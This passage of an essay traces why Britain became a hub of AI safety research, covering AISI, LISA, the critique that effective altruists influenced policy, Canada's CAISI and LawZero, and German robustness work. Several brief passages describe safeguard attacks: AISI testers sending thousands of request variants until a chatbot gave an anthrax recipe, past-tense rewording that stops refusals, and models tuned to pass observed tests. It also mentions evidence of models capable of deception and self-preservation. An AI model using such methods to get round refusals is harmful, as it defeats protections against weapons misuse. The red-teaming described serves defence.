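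The London part of MATS used the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. LISA rents desks to safety researchers and small organisations, and it has housed Apollo Research, the training charity BlueDot Impact and several programmes for new researchers. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues report in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that residents have gone on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and universities, but they do not say how many. Sharing an office also helps employers find staff. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, the head of Leap Labs, a small research company, wrote that its first full-time research hire was someone she had met there.

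Fox and colleagues say they chose London because it was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and because many people there wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California for reasons of visas, partners, family or culture. They thought that training programmes came to London regularly in large part because British immigration rules were easier than American ones. They were looking for supporters, so they had reason to make London sound good, but they made a modest case, presenting it partly as a place for people who cannot live in Berkeley.

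Close ties to Berkeley are most useful when a trainee who has spent three months there moves to London, because the trainee can keep the same mentor, research project and working language. Toronto is also English-speaking and is closer to California, but it had fewer safety organisations for a trainee to join afterwards.

The British government has also used these ties to expand into San Francisco. Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, reported that UK AISI announced an office there in May 2024. A research director would lead a team of technical staff at the office, in addition to the 30 or more in London, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. UK AISI wanted to recruit "on both sides of the Atlantic" and work closely with its new American counterpart. The two governments had already agreed that their institutes would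 exchange expert staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

AISI does not seem to have published how many of its staff work in San Francisco, so the office's importance is hard to judge. The decision to open it suggests that some people AISI wanted to hire would not move to Britain, even for a well-funded employer in London.

### Whether English made the difference

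English alone cannot explain Britain's position, since Canada, Ireland and Australia share the language and none has nearly as many safety researchers. The shared language may have hurt the smaller countries by making it easier for their people to leave. Legg came to London from New Zealand, Ord to Oxford from Australia and Ó hÉigeartaigh to Oxford from Ireland.

A country also does not need to be English-speaking to take part in the field today, because machine learning researchers everywhere publish in English and use it at conferences. More than 200 people attended an alignment workshop in London in March 2026, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The event's page, *London Alignment Workshop*, lists Vienna and Singapore among earlier hosts.

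The period from 2005 to 2015 is harder to judge. In those years people learned about AI risk mainly from books, blog posts and long arguments in the comments. Working through hundreds of informal essays in a second language, and then debating them with strangers, is much harder than reading a technical paper. Fallenstein, Barasz and Tallinn managed it, and Bostrom and Sandberg are Swedish. But people who gave up or never came across the essays left no record, so these examples cannot show how many others the language kept out.

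Language probably mattered less for the researchers than for the donors, journalists and officials around them. A new field needs such people to understand what it is about, and most of them will not read a long book in a foreign language. Oxford researchers could use the same words and texts as their colleagues in Berkeley when they spoke to Parliament or the British press. A group in Paris or Berlin would have had to make the case in English and again in French or German.

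Even so, the researchers needed an institute that worked in English more than they needed an English-speaking country, and a university in Stockholm or Zurich could have housed one. English made Britain a more likely home for such an institute, but the host country probably didn't have to be English-speaking, even in the early years.

### Losing people to California

Close ties also make it easier for researchers to leave. Leike left FHI for DeepMind in London, but later moved to OpenAI in San Francisco. Owain Evans also went from FHI to the Bay Area, where there are more employers and the companies pay very well. Irving came to London from San Francisco and later co-founded Resolution, which plans to put its large office in Berkeley. A trainee who has made friends and found a mentor in Berkeley is presumably more likely to end up there than one who has never visited.

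Nobody seems to have published a count of how many safety researchers move in each direction, so it is unclear whether Britain gains or loses overall. But looking only at departures overstates the loss. Irving spent several years in London before Resolution, and might never have come without the connections that also made it easy to leave. Some of the people who left had entered the field only because researchers in Oxford and Berkeley were talking to each other.

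California also attracts researchers from Canada, Germany and France, so losing people to the Bay Area threatens Britain's second place only if Britain loses many more than its rivals do. These losses have a larger effect on the gap between Britain and the United States.

American immigration rules probably limit how many safety researchers Britain loses to Berkeley. If Fox and colleagues are right about why people work in London, some researchers there would rather be in Berkeley but cannot easily get a visa. Britain could then lose some of them if the United States became easier to enter.

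## The case for a receptive government

At the start of 2023 Britain had no public body that tested advanced AI for catastrophic risks. By the end of the year it had AISI, with £100 million of public money, and by 2025 AISI employed more safety researchers than any other British organisation. The last of the five explanations is that the British state deserves the credit, especially because so few steps separate an outside adviser from the prime minister.

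A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually create a public body without passing a law, and does not have to negotiate its funding with a legislature controlled by another party. Researchers who persuade a handful of people in Downing Street can therefore change national policy within months. Experts in many countries worried about AI, but on this account the government gave those in Britain a budget, an office on Parliament Square and a way to access unreleased models.

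Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, gave a similar account to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. He said the institute succeeded because it had early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. A rich donor could have paid the staff, but would have struggled to get the same access to companies' models and to classified knowledge about weapons.

### Nine years of advice

Researchers had been advising the government about extinction long before 2023. Two philosophers from Oxford's FHI contributed a chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), to the chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014, which was about innovation and risk. They argued that policymakers should take account of unlikely events that could end humanity early. According to FHI, the chapter covered AI, biotechnology and geoengineering, and explained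 how to weigh such risks ethically. It was six pages long, and the volume carried a notice that its contributors' views were not government policy.

For several years the advice had little visible effect on AI policy. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, found that politicians in this period worried mostly about bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It also suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but on the ethical use of AI. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy followed. A section near the end of the 2021 National AI Strategy did propose some work on catastrophic risks.

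The three people who wrote this history all work at GovAI, so they had good reason to notice early signs of their own field's influence. They found few, which is fairly good evidence that the field had little influence before 2023.

The researchers tried again after the pandemic gave ministers a fresh reason to think about unlikely disasters. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) proposed ways to make Britain more resilient to extreme risks. Its eleven authors came from FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They found that official risk assessments tended to leave out extreme risks, and that the government planned for the kinds of disaster it had already seen. For example, FHI noted when it announced the report that the government's pandemic plans had assumed influenza. Ord's submission to Parliament,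 *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, proposed several new public bodies, including a research unit for AI and biosecurity.

The government did not set up Ord's unit, but the report brought together people who later became influential. Jade Leung, one of its authors, became AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister. Ord had already advised both the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to the author notes in *Future Proof*. In the week after publication, three of the report's authors appeared on a podcast hosted by Matt Clifford, who later represented Sunak in preparing the 2023 summit.

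When a prime minister became interested in AI safety, people in Britain had already written down what a government could do, and some of them knew how Whitehall worked. None of this shows that the report caused AISI.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Even in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the government's white paper on AI regulation barely mentioned existential risk. It kept the policy of asking existing regulators to deal with AI where people use it, and proposed no new rules for the companies that develop it.

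The change came over the next eight months. In April the government started a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. In May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They began by discussing what AI could do for the British economy, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a statement that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November, and all three agreed to let the taskforce test their new models before release, which they had not agreed with any other government.

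The agreement was so vague that when Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access", his staff still had to work out what this meant. Officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, so that they could study a model's internal workings. The companies would not consider it, because the weights are their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for them too. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they planned through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

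A company that could watch the tests run through the chat interface could adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type in classified information, so they ask about something similar but harmless instead. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that can give detailed advice on working with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

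The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. Ritchie and colleagues describe its declaration as the first major international statement on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

This sequence is good evidence that a centralised state can act quickly, but much weaker evidence that centralisation explains why the state acted at all. Britain had the same constitution in 2014, when Beckstead and Ord's chapter had so little effect. By 2023, ChatGPT had made the subject seem urgent and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had taken a personal interest. When he later sought permission to work for Anthropic, the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs described him as the "driving force"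 behind the summit, in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Under the same system, a prime minister who didn't take the subject seriously could easily have ignored it.

### What AISI added to the centre

AISI gave technical researchers a third kind of employer, alongside AI companies and non-profits. Its funding has grown well beyond the initial £100 million. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that it had £360 million in government backing, compared with about $10 million that year for its American counterpart. The British sum probably covers several years, in which case the comparison exaggerates the gap. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according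 to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science department that housed it.

Its researchers can earn up to £145,000 a year, and senior leaders more. That is generous for the civil service, but some staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to take the job. A few described it to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they did not plan to stay long.

AISI can offer researchers unusual work instead of a company salary. One of its teams tries to break through the safeguards of leading models. In a demonstration for The New York Times, a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for anthrax. The testers then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of variations on the request until it gave them a recipe. AISI passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen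 weaknesses that could have helped people make biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Few people outside the companies can do this work, because few others get access to the models that early.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for leaving DeepMind for AISI in April 2024. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also thought he could achieve more at AISI, since very few senior technical people worked close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed that AISI was the better choice.

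Irving gives a third reason later in the piece. Safety work inside an AI company also speeds up AI, and although he believed the benefits were often worth it, he found those arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At AISI he was confident that his work was good overall. This was a recruitment post on his employer's website, so he had reason to be positive. But the discomfort he describes must be common in the field, and an employer that builds no models of its own can relieve it. Irving left two years later to lead Resolution.

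Not every AISI hire gave Britain another safety researcher. Irving was already doing safety research in London, so his move left the national headcount unchanged until DeepMind replaced him. Other recruits did add to it. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and might never have worked in the field otherwise. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of where AISI's staff were before they joined, which would be the best single measure of what it added.

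The institute also funds researchers it does not employ. Besides the Alignment Project, it runs a Challenge Fund for work on AI security. The £5 million fund gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can pay for at least 25 projects. These are useful sums for a university group, and public money for this work was hard to get before 2015.

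### What the dates rule out

Most of Britain's safety organisations were founded before the government took an interest in them. Of the 13 British organisations in the 2025 headcount, nine opened before 2023, and those nine have 151 of the 265 FTEs. Some of those jobs date from 2023 or later, and government attention may have helped fund them, but the state cannot have caused the founding of FHI, DeepMind, the Cambridge centres or GovAI.

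AISI also does not explain why the other organisations opened in 2023. The London Initiative for Safe AI started two months before the Bletchley Park summit. The taskforce could have encouraged the initiative's founders, but they gave other reasons for choosing London.

AISI still adds greatly to the size of the centre. If it had never existed and all 75 of its FTEs had gone abroad, Britain would have 190 and would still be second. Britain's rank therefore does not seem to depend on a receptive government, at least by the 2025 figures. Without one, though, Britain would have a much smaller lead, far less technical research, and no British body outside the companies that regularly sees new models before the public does.

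The government probably also made existing organisations more valuable. A governance researcher in Oxford or London has more reason to stay there if ministers want advice. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) calls AISI the "anchor" of Britain's part in international talks on AI governance, and says that an industry of more than 12,500 people in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, has grown around it. It is hard to believe that AISI caused this growth, since most firms check AI systems for ordinary commercial reasons. The claim about international talks is more plausible, although Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI at the time and so belonged to the community that benefits.

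### Whether effective altruists captured policy

Some critics think the government was receptive because the effective altruism movement had placed its people around it. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans, and on links between his advisers and the movement. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* made a similar case, based on an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit.

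The article reports that David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, though it does not say how much was research funding. Paul Christiano, another member, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. The government was also working with his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on the summit. The article also reports that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, and that Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken $10 million from Google over several years. The department responsible for the taskforce said that its normal policy on conflicts of interest applied, but did not answer when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice.

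The criticism combines two accusations. The first is that effective altruists steered the government towards remote dangers and away from harms AI was already causing. The second is that AI companies benefited, because talk of future catastrophe distracts from their present conduct and could justify rules that keep out new competitors. Both could be true, but they need different evidence, since money from Open Philanthropy does not show that someone serves Google's interests.

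The two main accounts of the May 2023 meeting emphasise different things about the companies' role. In TIME's version, Sunak brought up the risks himself. Three years later, he told The New York Times that the company heads had described how fast AI was improving and said the pace surprised even them. Both may have happened. If the companies wanted to use the government to protect themselves, they got a fairly comfortable arrangement, with voluntary tests run by taxpayer-funded experts. But they also let outsiders search their unreleased products for embarrassing faults, which would be odd if their aim was to avoid scrutiny. Sunak's later job with Anthropic doesn't show what he intended in 2023, but it has made him harder to defend.

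The charge about effective altruism has a largely practical answer. In 2023 few people knew how to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities, and most of them had worked for an AI company or taken money from the movement's donors, because almost nobody else had paid for such work. A taskforce without such links would have had very little relevant experience. To avoid a conflict of interest, Hogarth, who had invested early in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the taskforce. The sale was costly, since by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion for the company, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023.

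The policy also outlasted the people accused of capturing it, as Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. When Kyle, the new technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, some observers expected it to drop the more speculative risks and focus on crime and national security. But Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government should not ignore this. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI affects society today and might have been expected to side with the critics, but according to CEPA it has described AISI's work as "world-leading".

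These replies are reasonably strong against the claim that officials served a private interest at the public's expense. They do little to rebut the weaker claim that a small, well-funded network had much better access to Downing Street than people with other worries about AI. That claim is probably right. Leung's path from *Future Proof* to AISI and the membership of the taskforce are both examples of this access.

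If so, the government's receptivity was not a fully separate cause. It came partly from the research community the government went on to employ, and so from Oxford, DeepMind and the donors. Without those three, Sunak might still have held a summit after ChatGPT, since leaders in other countries were worried too. But perhaps nobody would have suggested a testing institute to him, and he would have had fewer people in Britain to staff one.

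### Testing other countries' models

AISI depends on companies that the British government cannot command. Even DeepMind, the one leading laboratory with its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later testing was still voluntary, and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was urging the party to keep its promise.

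For a while the voluntary system worked well. In the spring of 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings within a week. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had seen both Mythos and its successor Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

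Less than three months later, the access had gone. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only place reviewing such systems. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

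It then emerged that the White House had a part in Anthropic's decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official gave the reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to organisations in the United States, and said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as soon as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

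The White House reversed its request in October, after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the settlement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

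The interruption lasted only about five weeks and probably changed nobody's decision about where to work. But early access is one of the main things AISI can offer a researcher who could earn far more at a company. A longer loss of access would make AISI an ordinary government laboratory that studies models after everyone else has them. The AI Biosecurity Lab that the government announced later in October has a similar weakness, since it will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

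Closeness to the prime minister also carries a risk at home. Within days of taking office in July 2026, Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the Lords that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of the most advanced models. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but a less interested successor could close it about as quickly as Burnham moved it.

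On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and said that humans must remain in control of AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript, in which Burnham credits Sunak, a Conservative, with founding a "global asset".

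Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should have reason to trust that AI will do good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, however, the prime minister has only "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham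 replied that people in the laboratories had themselves told him that governments needed to intervene.

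## Why Canada did not take second place

Canada is a hard case for most of the five explanations. A Canadian prime minister can create a public body about as easily as a British one. Most Canadians speak English, and Toronto and Montreal are much closer to California than London is. Two founders of deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind today's AI, made their careers in Canada: Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Yet the 2025 headcount lists only 10 FTEs in Canada, all at an organisation that opened that year, compared with 265 in Britain.

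### What Canada had by 2017

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that gets much of its money from governments, supported work on neural networks when most AI researchers considered them a dead end. It helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it started a research programme that he led and Bengio joined. Canada therefore had a funder willing to back an unfashionable subject for years, much as FHI had in James Martin, but the subject CIFAR chose was how to make AI work.

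Once deep learning had succeeded, the government tried to keep Canada's lead. Its March 2017 budget included C$125 million (then about £75 million) for a national AI strategy, more than 50 times Martin's first gift to FHI. CIFAR ran the first phase to attract, train and keep researchers, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It worked with three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. By May 2026 CIFAR had awarded research chairs to 143 people and committed all C$162.2 million of its funding for the chairs, The Logic (2026) reported.

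The strategy seems to have achieved its own aims. In ETO's broad count of AI safety articles, Canada and Britain each produced about 37 articles per million people. The Canadian articles received slightly more citations, averaging 39.8 each against 37.8 for the British ones. Canada had plenty of people able to work at organisations dedicated to preventing a catastrophe, but it was short of such organisations.

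### Catastrophic risk before 2023

Very few people in Canada worked on catastrophic risk from AI before 2023. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given Shane Legg his prize, but this doesn't seem to have led to a lasting research group. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant paid for some technical safety research by Bengio and other professors in Montreal, who did it alongside their ordinary work on machine learning.

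David Krueger was one of the exceptions, already worried about human extinction as a doctoral student in Montreal, but he left for a faculty job at Cambridge. In 2023 the British taskforce that became AISI hired him as a research lead and made Bengio an adviser within its first 81 days, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Britain was therefore using expertise from Montreal more than a year before Canada had its own safety institute.

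### Responsible AI

Montreal's AI researchers thought about ethics, but mostly about problems other than human extinction. In December 2018 the Université de Montréal launched the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which Bengio helped prepare. Its ten principles cover matters such as privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence, but none is about extinction.

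This approach lasted. In 2025, Catherine Régis, who co-directs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, called responsible AI "the signature of the Canadian AI ecosystem" (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

Responsible AI may have played the role in Montreal that existential risk played in Oxford. A student there who worried about where AI was heading could find respected professors, public money and like-minded colleagues, and would naturally take up fairness or privacy. In Oxford the same student might have met somebody from FHI. But the two subjects can coexist. London has the Ada Lovelace Institute as well as AISI, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre works on both present harms and extreme risks. Responsible AI probably made it less obvious that Canada had no equivalent of FHI, but it is unlikely to have stopped anyone from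 starting one.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio both said that the speed of progress had changed their minds. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. In interviews that spring he also explained why digital minds might overtake biological ones. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they learn, because they all have the same structure, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

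According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Bengio became alarmed in early 2023 while trying out ChatGPT. He was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away. The next month he wrote on his website that AI researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be dangerous.

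Both men acted when the danger looked close, so they did not need Parfit's argument about future generations, and neither relied on it. FHI had argued for 18 years that even remote dangers deserved study. That argument does not seem to have made AI catastrophe a priority for either man, although Bengio had accepted money to work on safety.

Not every senior Canadian scientist agreed with them. Richard Sutton, the best-known AI researcher in Edmonton, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

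### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian government followed Britain's example. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, first showed interest in a safety institute at the Bletchley Park summit, according to The Logic. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) opened a year later and was announced in Montreal on 12 November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). It had C$50 million for five years, a little under £30 million, while Britain's AISI had started with £100 million.

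CAISI also works differently from AISI. It has a small policy office in the innovation department and relies on other bodies for most of its research, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). CIFAR awards grants to outside researchers, and the National Research Council handles projects that the government chooses. There have been 13 of these projects so far, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CIFAR's programme received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. A one-year grant to a professor may fund excellent work, but it creates few permanent jobs in AI safety.

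The programme gave existential risk a lower priority than known and emerging risks such as deepfakes, bias and threats to privacy, which its directors said in February 2025 they would address first. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR gave C$2.4 million to 12 projects in the first year. Of the larger projects, one deals with fake evidence in the courts and another with AI that handles some dialects badly. The programme's remit also includes loss of human control, but as one subject among many.

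Some of the Canadian work closest to alignment has been funded through a British programme. In February 2026 CIFAR put C$1 million into AISI's Alignment Project, and four Canadian teams received C$165,000 each for a year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes their plans. Zhijing Jin in Toronto wants to use game theory to prove limits on how badly a group of AI agents can behave. Bei Jiang in Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model does something disastrous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, so researchers need statistical methods to estimate the risk indirectly.

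In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promised CAISI another C$50 million to track new risks and evaluate models. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the same strategy set aside C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses. Public indifference does not seem to explain these priorities, since the strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

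### LawZero

Canada's largest dedicated safety organisation is LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal on 3 June 2025. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence that the most advanced models were becoming capable of deception and self-preservation. Bengio had been working on the idea since spring 2024.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that judges whether statements are true but has no goals of its own. It could supervise other AI systems by estimating, before an agent takes an action, the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability is above a set limit. The scheme depends on those estimates being reliable in situations the system has never seen. LawZero's managers have not decided on a final product, but they first want a tool that other companies can attach to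 their existing models.

LawZero has grown quickly. It started with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will help it hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain computing power in Canada.

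Even if LawZero receives only part of this, its public funding could easily exceed the C$100 million promised to CAISI. Canada's largest commitment is to a non-profit that its most famous AI scientist had already started, whereas the British government built its own institute and recruited researchers to it.

### Whether Canada is catching up

Krueger has returned to Montreal, where he is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still lists his group of 15 FTEs under Cambridge. Even on the generous assumptions that the whole group moved with him and that all 40 of LawZero's staff are safety researchers, Canada would have about 55 FTEs, a fifth of Britain's 2025 total.

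If LawZero reached 300 staff, it would employ more people than all the British organisations in the 2025 count combined. But the British field has grown since then, and some of LawZero's staff will be in Berlin. A country with one very large employer would also be less of a centre than one with a dozen, because a researcher who fell out with LawZero's managers or lost faith in Scientist AI would have few other places to work in Montreal. Canada is growing quickly from a very low base, but it is still some way from second place.

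If Canada caught up, it would show that a country can build a large safety community without moral philosophers like Oxford's or the headquarters of a leading AI company. But it would show this only for the late 2020s, when governments already take the subject seriously and there are hundreds of trained people to hire. It would be weak evidence about whether Britain could have built one without FHI in 2005.

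### What Canada was missing

Canada lost people to the United States, including Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's doctoral students in Toronto, who later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Moving to the United States is easier for Canadians than for Britons, because a trade agreement lets Canadian citizens in many professions work there without entering the lottery for ordinary skilled-worker visas. Closeness to California may therefore have done Canada more harm than good. But emigration cannot explain most of the gap, because enough researchers stayed for Canada to publish as much per head as Britain. Some of those who left might have stayed for a good safety job, so emigration was partly a result of Canada having no employers that offered one.

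The lack of an effective altruist base is a better explanation. Canada had people interested in the movement, but no equivalent of its Oxford headquarters. Its support organisations also came late or stayed small. The *HΩ 2025 Review* reports that Horizon Omega, a non-profit that holds seminars and other events on AI safety, was still run by volunteers in 2025. Trajectory Labs, a shared office in Toronto for about 30 people, opened in January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, more than a year after its London counterpart. People in Toronto who wanted to do this work had to look abroad for employers. Most of the full-time safety researchers at Trajectory Labs work independently or remotely for non-profits, including Epoch AI and FAR.AI in the United States.

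The views of senior scientists probably mattered more in Canada than in Britain. FHI never needed the approval of Britain's leading AI researchers, since Bostrom had a donor and a friendly philosophy centre. In Canada, most of the public money went through CIFAR and three institutes built around people like Hinton and Bengio. As long as those scientists thought superhuman AI was several decades away, a young researcher who disagreed could find almost no support in the country.

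The evidence therefore suggests that Canada fell behind mainly because it had no early institute, and that nobody made up for this later because of senior scientists' doubts. This is partly circular, because a centre consists partly of institutes, but FHI began with a handful of people and many more gathered around it. The best evidence comes from Montreal after Bengio changed his mind. The city's language, universities and distance from California were the same as before, yet within about a year of its opening, LawZero had four times the staff listed for it in the 2025 headcount. ChatGPT had also made donors and ministers much more willing to pay, so Bengio's change of mind may not explain all of this growth. But Open Philanthropy was willing to fund safety research in Montreal as early as 2017, when Bengio had only limited use for the money.

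## Why no comparable centre formed in Germany or France

Unlike Canada, the German-speaking countries had an early institute for catastrophic risk from AI, the Foundational Research Institute. It opened in 2013, a year after Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and moved from Berlin to London in 2019. France had no early institute, but by 2024 it had a stronger AI industry than Germany or Canada. Germany and France therefore each had some of what people credit for Britain's position, but in 2026 their non-profits devoted to catastrophic risk seem to employ only about two dozen people in total.

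### German research on robustness

Germany has plenty of researchers who could do technical safety work. It publishes slightly more articles than Britain on AI safety, as ETO broadly defines it, but they average fewer citations (32.3 per article against 37.8). The Technical University of Munich alone produced 340 of these articles between 2019 and 2024.

One German speciality is robustness, the study of whether small changes to an input can make a system fail. Andriushchenko (2025), in *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, uses the example of an image classifier that is 92 per cent sure a photo shows a cat. After a tiny change to the photo, it is 99 per cent sure that it shows a vending machine. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for an image *x*, an attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some small limit *ε*, such that

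*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Researchers in the neighbouring field of verification try to prove that no such *δ* exists for a given *x* and *ε*. A company that puts AI into cars or factory machines has good commercial reasons to want that proof.

Robustness research overlaps with work on catastrophic risk, but it usually deals with outsiders attacking a system. Alignment researchers also worry about a model that pursues a bad goal when nobody is attacking it. The skills still carry over well. Maksym Andriushchenko wrote a doctorate on robustness and then moved to the safety of language models, where he found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can stop a model from refusing it.

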